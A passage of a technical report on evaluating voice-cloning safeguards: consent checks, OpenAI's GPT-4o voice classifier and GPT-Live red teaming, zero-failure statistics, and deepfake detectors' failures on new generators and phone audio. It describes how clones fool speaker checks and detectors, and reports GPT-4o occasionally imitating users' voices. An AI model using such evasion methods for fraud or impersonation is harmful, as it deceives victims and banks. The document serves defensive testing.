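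The research on spoofing therefore applies directly to consent checks. Like the verifiers in Hong and colleagues' study and ASVspoof 5, a consent check may reject most human impostors but accept many clones. A company could test its check with hundreds of human impostors, find almost no errors, and still have little protection against a clone reading the phrase. Neither Speechify's guide nor OpenAI's gives an error rate or threshold for human impostors or clones.

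A consent check is in some ways harder to secure than a bank's voice login. The bank usually enrols the real customer first, so an attacker has to match a recording they did not supply. The customer of a cloning service supplies both the voice sample to be cloned and the recorded consent statement. A match shows only that the two recordings sound like the same person, which would also be true if both came from the same synthetic voice. It does not establish who that person is or whether the account holder has any connection with them.

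Speech can fool a speaker verifier without sounding natural, as MaryTTS did in ASVspoof 5. Someone with a crude imitation of a voice might therefore pass a consent check and gain access to a much more convincing generator. So the protection a company gets from speaker matching depends partly on what other generators can do, which may change even if its own product doesn't.

A spoofing detector can check whether the consent recording is synthetic. It should be separate from the speaker comparison, because the comparison measures resemblance to the speaker, which a good clone has. If the company watermarks its output, it can also search the recording for that watermark, which might catch people who submit audio generated by its own system. Live capture makes it harder to upload a file, but the audit of Resemble AI showed the limits of live capture, and the best detectors in ASVspoof 2019 did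 badly on real replayed recordings.

The number of attempts also matters, because an imitation with a 5% chance of passing has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. A tester should find out how the system responds to repeated failures and whether opening a new account resets the count. Human review after several failures may improve security more than a slightly better verifier would.

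### GPT-4o's preset voices

An assistant such as ChatGPT can do without consent checks by offering only voices that the developer has already licensed. The remaining risk is that the model produces another voice anyway. A speech-to-speech model receives the user's voice as input and may continue in that voice when it answers, much as a zero-shot generator continues from a sample.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o imitated the user's voice in rare cases during testing. The external testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases between March and June 2024, using an internal tool for the first three and the iPhone app, which was close to what a customer would use, for the last.

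OpenAI used two defences. It trained the model on example answers in the voice that the developer had selected. It also added an output classifier, a separate program that compares the voice being generated with the chosen preset and stops the conversation if they don't match. OpenAI reported these results for the classifier:

| Language | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.96 |
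| Other languages | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Recall is the share of wrong voices that the classifier caught. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct, so about 4% of the English alarms were false. The test set included other preset voices, clips in which the model used a voice from the prompt, and recordings of various people.

This classifier is also a kind of speaker verifier, but its task is easier than that of a consent check. It has to recognise a few voices that OpenAI knows in advance, and it examines sound from OpenAI's own model. A user can influence that sound only through the conversation. Good results for this classifier are therefore more believable than equally good ones for a consent check that accepts recordings from anywhere.

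OpenAI does not give the number of clips, so the classifier's recall of 1.0 could mean that it caught 30 wrong voices out of 30 or 3,000 out of 3,000. OpenAI also says that the classifier caught all "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice, without defining "meaningful". The definition could matter if the model gradually drifts from a preset voice towards the user's.

The precision figure depends on how many of the clips had the wrong voice. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 did and the classifier caught them all. A precision of 0.96 would mean about 21 false alarms among the 500 correct clips, or 4.2%. If only 100 had the wrong voice, the same precision would mean about four false alarms among the other 900, or 0.5%. A product manager who wants to know how many ordinary conversations will be cut off needs the false alarm rate, which can't be calculated from the published figures.

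OpenAI considered the remaining risk minimal. That may have been right, since the imitation was rare and the classifier caught every known case. However, the word "rare" is the only indication of how often the model itself failed. The classifier runs while the audio is being generated, so testers should also measure how much of a wrong voice the user hears before the audio stops.

### GPT-Live and its missing numbers

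OpenAI published its card for GPT-Live in July 2026. The two GPT-Live models can listen and speak at the same time, so they can respond to interruptions without waiting for a turn. The red teamers tested for impersonation, scams, childlike voices and inferences about sensitive traits.

The testers worked without the product's live safeguards, which can interrupt an answer or end the call. This is a good way to find weaknesses in the model that the safeguards might hide, but a thorough evaluation also needs tests of the complete product, like those done with the iPhone app in the final phase of GPT-4o's red teaming.

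OpenAI turned to other risks because the models were "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation, apparently even before safety training. This is a sensible use of limited testing time if the early tests were extensive enough to detect a rare failure.

OpenAI's description of the red teaming omits the number of attempts, speakers, languages and failures, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls worked. It also doesn't explain what would have counted as a failure. Speaking one sentence in the user's voice is different from doing a poor impression of a celebrity, and testers could reasonably disagree about whether the impression breaks the rules.

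OpenAI discusses some figures from its other safety tests. On emotional reliance, for example, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the previous voice model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those tests used difficult prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models handled them badly, so the scores don't show how often problems occur in normal use. They also don't measure how often the model imitates voices. OpenAI does not say in the card whether GPT-Live's live checks include a voice classifier like GPT-4o's.

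OpenAI's current rules also allow eligible customers to give GPT-Live a voice copied from a recording. For those customers, imitation is an intended feature, and the main protection is the consent check rather than the model's refusal to imitate. Testing whether the assistant follows its policy in conversation does not show whether the consent check works, so a product that offers both preset and custom voices needs both kinds of test.

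### What no failures in 300 trials can show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get an assistant to imitate them, and it never does. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The testers can rule out a failure rate of 2%, which would produce no failures only 0.2% of the time, but not a rate of 0.5%, which would produce none 22% of the time.

The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the result. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

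(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. There is also a simple approximation, called the rule of three. When p is small, the chance of no failures in n trials is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n:

| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
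| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate could be much lower than these limits, or zero. But 300 clean trials are weak evidence about a product with millions of users. If an assistant imitated its user once in every 10,000 conversations, a test of 300 conversations would find nothing 97% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten people making 30 attempts each produce 300 results, but the model may respond in much the same way to the same voice every time. In the extreme case where each speaker's result never changes, the team has only ten independent results, and the failure rate among speakers could be as high as 26%. The correct upper limit is probably between 1% and 26%. As in imitation tests, extra speakers usually help more than extra prompts.

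Random trials also underestimate what a determined attacker can do. The limit of 1% applies to conversations like those in the test, but an attacker looks for unusual ones and reuses whatever works. Red teamers search in a similar way, so the failure rate they find may be far higher than the rate in ordinary use. Testers should report random trials and deliberate attacks separately, because a combined rate describes neither.

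The same arithmetic applies to the classifier meant to catch these failures. If it catches all 300 wrong voices in a test, it could still miss 1% of wrong voices in general. If the model produced a wrong voice in 1% of conversations and the classifier missed 1% of those, a wrong voice would get through in one conversation in 10,000. But the two failures might not be independent. Voices that drift only slightly from the preset may be the hardest for the classifier to detect, so testers should run the complete product rather than multiply the two rates.

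### What testers should report

For an assistant, testers should define what counts as a failure before testing begins, and the report should give the number of attempts, speakers and languages. It should give results for the model alone and for the complete product, along with the classifier's error rates and the number of clips used to measure them. If there were no failures in 300 attempts by 300 speakers, the report should give those numbers and state that the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which is much more useful than reporting only "no failures".

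For a cloning service, testers should submit different kinds of consent recording and count how many get through. In this invented example, the team tests 300 volunteers and submits each kind of recording once for every volunteer:

| Consent recording | Accepted |
|---|---|
| The volunteer reading the right phrase | 285 of 300 |
| The volunteer reading a different phrase | 0 of 300 |
| Another person reading the right phrase | 3 of 300 |
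| A clone of the volunteer reading the right phrase | 120 of 300 |

The check works well against careless or unsophisticated customers. It accepted another person's voice only 1% of the time, although the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. It also rejected 5% of honest volunteers, who would need to try again or get help from staff. But it accepted 40% of the clones, so a company that published only the first three rows would make the check look far stronger than it is.

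If the service uses live capture, testers should test replayed recordings as a separate category. They should also name the generators that made the clones, and break down rejections of honest users by accent, age and disability, since a speech recogniser that mishears some speakers will make it harder for them to consent.

The report should list the products, account types and software versions that the team tested, with the date of each test. Speechify introduced its speaker comparison and switched off the old consent method within six weeks. Results from early August would be out of date for the API by the end of September, and API results from either date might not apply to Studio.

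## Testing whether detectors recognise a generator they have never met

When a company releases a new voice model, no outside detector has been trained on its output. For a period afterwards, detectors may not recognise clones made by anyone who gets past the consent check or downloads the model. Testers can estimate that risk before the release by running existing detectors on the model's clones. Good scores on older test sets cannot replace this test, as the retest of ASVspoof 5's leading detectors on other collections showed.

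### The test in order

1. Choose several unrelated detectors, including at least one commercial product of the kind that banks and phone companies use.
2. Confirm that none of them has trained on the new model's output, or on that of an earlier version.
3. Pair each fake clip with a real clip of the same person saying the same words in the same recording conditions.
4. Fix each detector's threshold on separate recordings before anyone sees its scores for the new model.
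5. Report false acceptances for each generator separately, and false rejections for each source of real speech.

Unrelated detectors have different front ends and training data, so they are less likely to miss the same clones. According to *DeepFense*, a framework for building and comparing detectors, the pre-trained front end affects accuracy more than anything else and the classifier behind it has a negligible effect. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) found in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* that the front end also determines which frequencies a detector relies on.

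A company testing its own unreleased model has an advantage over academic researchers, because its clips can't be in anyone's training data. But the model may use a public codec or vocoder whose traces detectors have already learned. Testers should list the model's components and say which are new, as the ASVspoof 2019 organisers did.

The vendor of a commercial detector may keep the test clips and train on them, so testers need an agreement about that and should hold some clips back. The vendor may also update the detector during the test. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, checked for this by scoring the same 20 recordings every half hour, and the results never changed.

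Testers might set the threshold at the score that rejects 1% of real clips from people who appear nowhere else in the test, then count how many of the new model's clones the detector accepts. They can also report the equal error rate (EER) for comparison with other studies.

### Why detectors fail on new generators

Training a detector means adjusting it until it can separate a set of real clips from a set of fakes. The detector can rely on any consistent difference between the two sets, even one unrelated to synthesis. King gives several examples. Silence remained a clue after 2015, because real clips in the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof data tend to have longer silences at each end than the fakes. In the data for ADD, another series of detection challenges, real and fake clips differed considerably in loudness. Some fakes contain digital silence, a run of exact zeros that a microphone in a real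 room would not record. A detector can use such clues to get an excellent score and then fail on a generator that doesn't produce them.

Genuine traces of synthesis can be just as misleading if they are specific to one vocoder or codec. They can also appear in real speech. *AUDDT*, a toolkit for testing detectors on many datasets, reports that a widely used detector often labelled audio as fake because of harmless traces left by codecs, vocoders and speech enhancement. The detector also did much worse on fakes from diffusion models and on languages absent from its training data.

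*Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (2026) summarises an earlier study that divided detectors' failures on new generators into "hardness" and "difference". A new generator may be hard because it leaves little to detect, or merely different because its traces are unlike those in the detector's training data. To find out which, testers can train a detector on half of the new model's clips and test it on the other half. If it catches nearly all of them, the clips contain detectable traces that the original detector had not learned.

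### Changing one thing at a time

Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *TwinShift*, measured separately what a new speaker and a new generator do to a detector. They trained four detectors on real speech and on fakes from F5-TTS, then tested them on fakes from F5-TTS and HierSpeech++, with 50 speakers from the training data and 50 others. The average EERs, in per cent, were:

| Source of the fakes | Speakers from training | New speakers |
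|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, used in training | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| HierSpeech++, not used in training | 39.6 | 54.8 |

The detectors' performance fell far more with a new generator than with new speakers. The experiment is harsher than ordinary practice, though, because the four detectors had trained on only one generator and none had a large pre-trained front end.

Guessing gives an EER of 50%. An EER above that means the detector tends to rate fakes as more likely to be genuine than real speech. Reversing the scores would help, but someone who doesn't know which clips are fake can't tell that the scores need reversing.

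In a larger experiment, Hong and colleagues paired each of six generators with its own speakers, trained the detectors on one pair at a time and tested them on all six. Every detector had an EER below 5% on the generator it was trained on. Detectors trained on other generators usually did worst on OZSpeech, but those trained on OZSpeech detected it well, so the difficulty came from how its speech differed from that of the other generators.

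The results also depended on which generator was used for training and which for testing. RawNet2, a detector that works directly on the waveform, had an EER of 11% on MeloTTS after training on HierSpeech++. When it was trained on MeloTTS and tested on HierSpeech++, its EER was 42%, so the result in one direction is a poor guide to the result in the other.

Detectors transferred best among MeloTTS, ParlerTTS and ElevenLabs. RawBMamba trained on MeloTTS, for example, had an EER of 0.05% on ElevenLabs. But the real speech for all three generators came from the same two collections, while the other three generators each had a collection of their own. The detectors may have done well on a new generator partly because they had been trained on real speech from the same collections.

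Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for that explanation in *AUDETER*. They took real speech from four sources and made versions of every clip with 21 generators: 11 text-to-speech systems and 10 vocoders, which rebuilt the real recording. They could then change the sentences, the generator or the real speech while keeping the other two constant.

One detector was trained only on SparkTTS fakes and real clips recorded by volunteers. Its average EER across all the text-to-speech systems was 9.6% on sentences used in training and 10.0% on new ones, so the wording hardly mattered. On vocoder output, the average was about 50%. With real speech from the US Congress, the text-to-speech average rose from 10.0% to 48.2%.

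New speakers did little to weaken detection in TwinShift's first experiment because they came from the same collection as the old ones. A new source of recordings can weaken detection as much as a new generator can. For this reason, *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing detectors against several kinds of real speech. A tester who has time to match only some features of the real and fake clips should match recording conditions before wording.

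### Seven languages

Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues (2025), in *XMAD-Bench*, ran a similar test in seven languages. Every real clip has a fake counterpart with the same words in an imitation of the same voice. The researchers trimmed the silences, gave all clips the same sampling rate and made the fakes about as long as the originals, which removed several easy clues.

They trained six detectors in each language and tested them twice. The first test used new speakers but the same generators and the same source of real speech. The second changed the speakers, the generators and the source of real speech together. Three of the detectors are shown here. ResNet-50 is an image-recognition network applied to pictures of the sound, wav2vec 2.0 is a pre-trained speech encoder, and Whisper is a speech recogniser with a small classifier added. All three were at least 99.7% accurate in the first test.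 In the second, their accuracy in per cent was:

| Language | ResNet-50 | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 25.1 | 75.0 | 53.2 |
| English | 54.0 | 69.7 | 90.9 |
| German | 97.0 | 94.9 | 72.8 |
| Mandarin | 67.3 | 71.0 | 76.7 |
| Romanian | 76.4 | 78.1 | 75.7 |
| Russian | 33.9 | 61.8 | 93.9 |
| Spanish | 89.7 | 94.6 | 71.1 |

Half the clips were fake, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The Whisper detector was the most accurate of the six in English and Russian and the least accurate in German and Spanish. In the first test it was almost perfect in every language, so nobody could have predicted this variation between languages from those results.

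The Romanian result shows why testers should fix the threshold first. The Whisper detector got about a quarter of the clips wrong, yet its EER was only 2.2%. It ranked nearly all the clips correctly, but the threshold it learned in training was wrong for the new recordings.

Some of the generators in the second test were only partly new. In Romanian and Russian, for instance, the text-to-speech system VITS produced speech for both training and testing, and only the voice conversion system applied afterwards changed. Most detectors held up best in German and Spanish, the two languages whose training fakes included output from the voice converter OpenVoice. Training on OpenVoice may prepare a detector for other converters better than training on those converters prepares it for OpenVoice, as happened with some pairs in TwinShift, but the languages differ in too many other ways to be sure.

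### Testing each generator against each detector

Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, tested eight detectors on each generator separately. All eight had trained on the ASVspoof 2019 data. The abstract counts 17 generators, but the results cover 15. For six of them, the lowest EER that any of the eight detectors achieved came from one of these three, in per cent:

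| Generator | XLSR-SLS | XLSR-Conformer | RawBMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelGAN, an early neural vocoder | 0.6 | 0.8 | 35.2 |
| FastSpeech 2 | 2.6 | 26.7 | 49.2 |
| GRAD-TTS, a diffusion model | 44.3 | 2.3 | 23.1 |
| YourTTS | 5.5 | 15.5 | 34.2 |
| Matcha-TTS, a flow-matching model | 48.4 | 49.9 | 24.3 |
| MaskGCT, a codec model | 24.9 | 41.9 | 65.2 |

The newer designs evaded most detectors. The lowest EER any detector achieved was 30.9% on FireRedTTS-1S, another codec model, and 25.9% on BigVGAN, a recent vocoder. The BigVGAN result suggests that new vocoders can be hard to detect even when they only rebuild a real recording.

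A tester who used only XLSR-SLS would call GRAD-TTS nearly undetectable, while XLSR-Conformer detects it easily, even though the two detectors have the same pre-trained front end and training data. *DeepFense* found that the choice of classifier makes little difference on average, but it can still decide the result for a particular generator. RawBMamba was by far the weakest of the three detectors overall but the best on Matcha-TTS, so a mediocre detector can be worth including.

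FastSpeech 2, GRAD-TTS and Matcha-TTS all used a HiFi-GAN vocoder, so vocoder traces can't explain all of these differences. A mismatch between the real and fake speakers could explain some of them, because systems that can't clone voices used a default voice, while the real clips came from 39 other people.

It is also unclear which versions of the detectors Mao and colleagues ran. On ASVspoof 5, they report EERs of 29.12% for the detector AASIST and 36.04% for RawNet2. These figures exactly match those of the official baselines, which were trained on ASVspoof 5 rather than the 2019 data. They also report an EER of 1.73% for XLSR-SLS on ASVspoof 5, which would have beaten the challenge winner, but a public leaderboard lists 18.8% for the same design. The contrast between old and new generators is probably real, since other studies found it too, but the individual figures need checking.

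In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) ran eight existing detectors on English and Spanish clips from ten systems, including more recent generators such as Qwen3-TTS and CosyVoice 3. The best detector had an overall EER of 29.0%, and four of the eight had 47% or more. On Seed-VC, a voice conversion system, every detector had an EER of at least 41%.

The overall figures are hard to interpret because Sharma and Wang compressed or otherwise altered most of the fakes but none of the real clips. The Seed-VC result comes from unaltered clips, so it is easier to trust. The study's most lopsided result also comes from unaltered clips, where a detector built from a speaker verifier had an EER of about 10% on GLM-TTS but 63% on the voice converter OpenVoice.

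### How an average hides the new generator

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 fake clips from each of ten generators, nine of which were represented in its training data. It accepts 1% of the clips from those nine as genuine, or 10 per generator, and 600 of the clips from the tenth. In total it accepts 690 of 10,000 fakes, a false acceptance rate of 6.9%.

The detector catches 93% of the fakes in this particular mixture, but a fraudster using the new generator would get past it more often than not. The overall share of fakes it accepts also depends on how many clips come from the new generator. With 100 such clips instead of 1,000, the detector would accept 150 of 9,100 fakes, and the overall rate would fall to 1.6% without any improvement in the detector.

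The same thing happens in published results. ARCAS 290M, a commercial detector made by Neural Defend, caught 99.92% of the 788,227 fakes in SpeechFake, a public collection. Selvarajan and colleagues, who work for the company, report that 635 of the 665 fakes it missed came from one vocoder, BigVGAN. The detector missed about 5% of BigVGAN's clips and about 1 in 26,000 of the other fakes. A 5% miss rate is still good, but it is about 60 times the overall rate.

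Averages can also hide a detector that is getting worse. In the AUDETER study, Wang and colleagues retrained XLSR-SLS on their own data and tested it on three other collections. Its EERs, in per cent, were:

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| DFADD | 7.5 | 22.8 |
| SONAR | 24.7 | 14.6 |
| **Average** | **13.2** | **13.1** |

The average suggests that retraining made no difference, when in fact it greatly improved two results and tripled the error rate on the third.

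The main result for a new voice model should be each detector's false acceptance rate on that model alone, with its rates on older generators alongside for comparison. If a detector accepts 60% of the new model's clips but 1% of clips from older generators, the failure is specific to the new model. If it accepts 60% of clips from every generator, the detector is broken or its threshold is wrong, and the test shows little about the new model.

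### Detectors that do much better

Several detectors have very different results from these. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduced the widest public comparison, a leaderboard that scores detectors in the same way on 14 test sets. In Amphion Team's copy of the table, Teffic-Audio leads with a pooled EER of 1.454%, followed by three commercial systems with 1.6% to 2.3%. The best open model has 9.5%, and AASIST, which many academic studies use as a baseline, has 32.8%.

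The ranking depends on how the results are combined. The pooled figure uses one threshold for all the clips. If each test set has its own threshold and the 14 EERs are averaged, Modulate's second-placed system moves ahead, with an average of 1.10% compared with 1.24% for Teffic-Audio. Teffic-Audio's worst result on a single set is 7.0%.

The evaluation company Podonos tested detectors on newer clones. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, first published in May 2026, uses 4,524 English clips in six file formats, half of them real and half from commercial voice cloning systems. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, which followed within weeks, extended the comparison to 16 detectors. These are some of the results, in per cent:

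| Detector | Accuracy | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | 98.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Whispeak | 97.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Aurigin AI | 96.8 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Pindrop | 95.1 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Hive | 83.5 | 2.4 | 30.5 |
| Reality Defender | 71.3 | 53.7 | 3.6 |
| Best open model | 62.9 | 13.4 | 60.8 |

Four commercial detectors were more than 95% accurate, but of the others, Hive accepted almost a third of the fakes and Reality Defender rejected more than half of the real clips. The nine open models were between 48% and 63% accurate, which agrees with the academic studies. One of them scored exactly 50% because it labelled every clip as fake.

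The benchmark has since grown to 28 detectors. Thirteen now score above 95%, including at least one open model, and ARCAS 290M leads with 99.93%, or about three mistakes in the whole test. Resemble AI is also first on DFBench, another leaderboard, with 96.7%. These scores show that some detectors can recognise modern clones, although VoxENES and XMAD-Bench show that many freely available research detectors can't.

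### Were the generators really new?

A detector can do well on modern clones because it generalises, or because its developers trained it on the same generators. The difference may not matter to a bank whose detector works, but it matters a great deal to someone about to release a new model, because only a detector that generalises would catch that model's clones.

Teffic-Audio's score combines results on familiar and unfamiliar collections. Ten of its 14 test sets come from collections whose training parts Amphion Team also used, and its EER on two of these is zero. Two more sets come from ASVspoof 2021, which built on the 2019 data. The other two are In-the-Wild, where its EER is 1.3%, and SONAR, where it is 0.25%. These impressive results are the best evidence that Teffic-Audio can handle unfamiliar collections, but some of the generators in its training data may also have made the clips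 in these two sets.

Outsiders usually know even less about the training data of commercial detectors. Selvarajan and colleagues state that they did not adjust ARCAS 290M for any of the benchmarks they report, but it may still have been trained earlier on clips from the same generators. The clones in Podonos's test came from commercial services that any detector company could also use to make training clips.

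Another weakness of the Podonos test is that only the labels are secret. Companies download the clips, run their own detectors and send back the answers. A dishonest company could have people label the clips by ear, or compare several detectors' answers, and even an honest one can learn from its score and try again. The rise in the top score from 98% to 99.93% may reflect better detectors, growing familiarity with the test, or both.

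The ImageCLEF 2026 competition comes closer to a test on unseen generators. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) explains that competing teams cloned the voices of 16 speakers, and other teams had to detect the cloned speech without knowing in advance which generators had produced it. Their detectors might still have been trained on speech from some of those generators.

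Testing on an unreleased model removes most of this uncertainty, at least on the day of the test. If ARCAS 290M or Resemble AI's detector caught 98% of clones from a model that nobody outside the company had used and that shared no components with public models, the result would be much stronger evidence of generalisation than any leaderboard score.

### Who runs the tests and who profits

Podonos sells evaluation services to voice AI companies, and its website features work it did for Resemble AI, whose detector came first in Podonos's first two rounds. This makes Podonos less independent than a university or government laboratory, though it doesn't mean the results are wrong, and a competitor has since taken the lead. Resemble AI also sells voice cloning, so its detector may have an advantage if any of the fakes came from Resemble's own generators.

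The companies that did well use the results as advertising. Ahmed (2026), Resemble AI's chief executive, describes the benchmark as neutral in *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results*. Sennhauser writes in *Independently benchmarked as the leader in accuracy and cost efficiency*, on Aurigin AI's website, that the benchmark confirms the company's lead in accuracy, although Aurigin AI came second in the first round and third in the next.

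Academic researchers have an interest too, because a new benchmark attracts more attention if existing detectors fail on it. Old open detectors are also the easiest to obtain. Mao and colleagues used eight trained on data from 2019, and Hong and colleagues used four with no large pre-trained front end. Both choices are legitimate, but they made failure more likely. Selvarajan and colleagues cite Deepfake-Eval-2024, an independent study that included eight commercial detectors. The best of these was 89% accurate on audio that circulated in 2024, which is below the leaders' scores on Podonos's test but far above most research detectors' scores on new generators.

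### Do the proposed remedies work?

More varied training data helps if developers handle it carefully. Amphion Team tested each part of its method in turn, which gives an unusually clear picture of what worked:

| Training method | Pooled EER |
|---|---|
| 14 collections of fakes and real speech, mixed at random | 7.2% |
| Equal numbers of clips from each generator | 6.5% |
| Five more collections of real speech | 5.4% |
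| Adding one common method of distorting the clips | 5.9% |
| Using a wide range of distortions instead | 1.5% |

The distortions include echoes, background noise, compression and gaps like those in internet calls. Adding them to the training audio, known as augmentation, made by far the largest difference. Most of the gain came from test sets with compressed or degraded audio. On ASVspoof 5, for instance, the EER fell from 17.8% to 1.4%, while on In-the-Wild it barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. Augmentation seems to have improved the detector's handling of poor recordings more than its ability to recognise new generators.

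Wang and colleagues tested new generators more directly in the AUDETER study. They trained detectors on ten of the AUDETER generators and tested them on the others, with real speech from a new source. XLSR-SLS had an EER of 22.0% before training on any AUDETER data and 1.8% afterwards. RawNet2, a smaller detector with no pre-trained front end, improved only from 33.2% to 28.4%. The AUDETER vocoders include four versions of MelGAN, so some of the generators in the test may have been closely related to ones in the training data.

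More training data can also make a detector worse, as the retrained detector's result on DFADD showed. Wang and colleagues think that a few generators with strong traces, especially SparkTTS and BigVGAN, had dominated the training. They first trained a detector without these two, so that it learned what the other fakes had in common, then added them in a second stage that penalised it for forgetting. With a similar detector, this reduced the EER on DFADD from 27.7% to 6.3%, while the EER on In-the-Wild rose only from 2.0% to 2.3%. *DeepFense* also found that training on CodecFake, a collection of codec speech, worked well on other data, while training on the 2023 ADD data failed badly.

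Large pre-trained front ends are the other remedy with good support. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) found that detectors using them were better at catching unfamiliar fakes, and attributed this to the front ends' size and to the amount and quality of speech they had learned from. With Amphion Team's full training method, the small detector AASIST had a pooled EER of 15.7%, compared with 6.1% for the smaller version of the XLS-R front end and 4.4% for the larger one. Size isn't the only factor, though, since w2v-BERT 2.0, which Teffic-Audio uses, did better than the larger XLS-R with about 60% as many parameters.

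A detector that has learned the wrong clues will perform poorly even with a pre-trained front end. Of the two detectors in VoxENES trained on ASVspoof 5, the one with a pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 front end had an EER of 51.5%, and the other had 29.0%. A detector that does well on average can also work better for some people than for others. *DeepFense* found severe biases in high-performing detectors related to audio quality, language and the speaker's gender.

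King favours detectors that draw a tight boundary around real speech, and he reports that one of them has the best result on the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof tasks. But its training still included fakes, and those tasks are too old to show how it would handle a codec model from 2026.

A more direct remedy is for the company releasing a model to give samples to detector developers before the release. In TwinShift, every detector performed well on the generators it had trained on, and the AUDETER results suggest that large detectors can learn many generators at once. Testers should measure how well detectors recognise the model before they train on the samples, to show the risk from detectors that nobody has updated, and again afterwards, to show how much an update would help.

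The second result may not last. People who download an open model can retrain it or replace its vocoder, and the altered version may leave traces that the updated detectors don't recognise. For an open release, testers should therefore make a few such changes themselves and test each altered version as a separate generator.

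## Testing detection after phone calls, compression and tampering

In all four fraud scenarios the cloned voice may reach its victim over a phone line, but most tests of unseen generators use clean audio files. A bank's detector receives the fraudster's audio only after a loudspeaker, a noisy room and a phone network have altered it.

### What a phone call removes

*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes how Podonos imitates phone calls in a new version of its test. Podonos reduces each clip to 8,000 values per second, keeps only the sound between 300 and 3,400 Hz, and applies one of five codecs from landline, mobile and internet calls. Another version imitates 4G and 5G calls, which keep frequencies up to about 7,000 Hz. Even with the worst codec, a speech recogniser got only 11% of the words wrong, so the speech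 stays intelligible. Podonos had not yet published any detector's results on the phone versions, so the 99.93% accuracy at the top of its leaderboard applies only to clips that never went through a phone codec.

The effect of missing frequencies depends on the detector. Ge and colleagues removed one frequency band at a time from recordings of speech with background sound. For a detector with an XLS-R front end, removing everything below 800 Hz raised the EER on fake speech from 21% to 33%. For a detector built on Whisper, removing the band between 7,200 and 8,000 Hz raised the EER most, from 23% to 28%. An ordinary phone call removes all of that higher band but only part of the range below 800 Hz, so it could affect the two detectors differently.

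Lossy codecs discard detail that listeners hardly notice, including some of the traces a voice generator leaves. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) tested a simple classifier that used 36 measurements of the voice. Its equal error rate (EER) rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the codecs differed from its training conditions. For a version that used only four measurements of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, the EER rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, mainly because it started out higher.

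### Fakes sent through real calls

Software can imitate a codec, but a real call adds the phone's own processing, the room and the way people talk to each other. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, had 80 people role-play honest and fraudulent calls to call-centre agents. The fraudulent callers used synthetic voices, fed directly into the phone or played through a loudspeaker.

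At a threshold that rejected 1% of the real speech, the best overall detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed in directly and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. The two groups came from different calls, so the loudspeaker may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the extra room echo will expose a fake, as it did in the simulated replay task of ASVspoof 2019.

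These results came from detectors trained on fakes that the researchers had sent through phone calls. Detectors trained only on public collections and clean clones did much worse. Adding about 70,000 clips from phone calls helped more on the real calls than adding nearly 480,000 clips from a set built with vocoders and neural codecs. A small detector trained on all the extra data also beat detectors about 90 times its size trained without it. A developer whose detector fails on phone calls should therefore collect better training recordings before paying for a larger model.

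### A grid of conditions

Testers can reuse the real and fake clips from their test of unseen generators and put every clip through every condition. The conditions should come from the fraud scenarios: phone codecs for a fake family emergency call, video-call compression for an impersonated executive, and MP3 or similar compression for a fake political clip online. The basic set should also include noise, loudspeaker playback and a neural codec. Some tests should combine conditions, because a call from a busy street has both noise and a phone codec.

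It also helps to include a row for audio with narrowed bandwidth but no codec. Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of bandwidth and codec separately in *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes*, for the related task of identifying which generator made a fake.

The detector's threshold must stay the same in every row, because an operator will not know what each caller's voice has been through. In this invented example, the team has set it to reject 1% of clean real clips:

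| Condition | Real clips rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean file | 1% | 5% |
| Narrow bandwidth only | 2% | 14% |
| Phone codec | 2% | 38% |
| Neural codec | 37% | 3% |
| Street noise and phone codec | 15% | 30% |

With equal numbers of real and fake clips, the detector is 80% accurate under both the phone codec and the neural codec. However, it accepts more than a third of cloned voices under the phone codec and rejects more than a third of genuine customers under the neural codec. If the operator loosened the threshold to reject fewer customers, the detector would accept even more clones.

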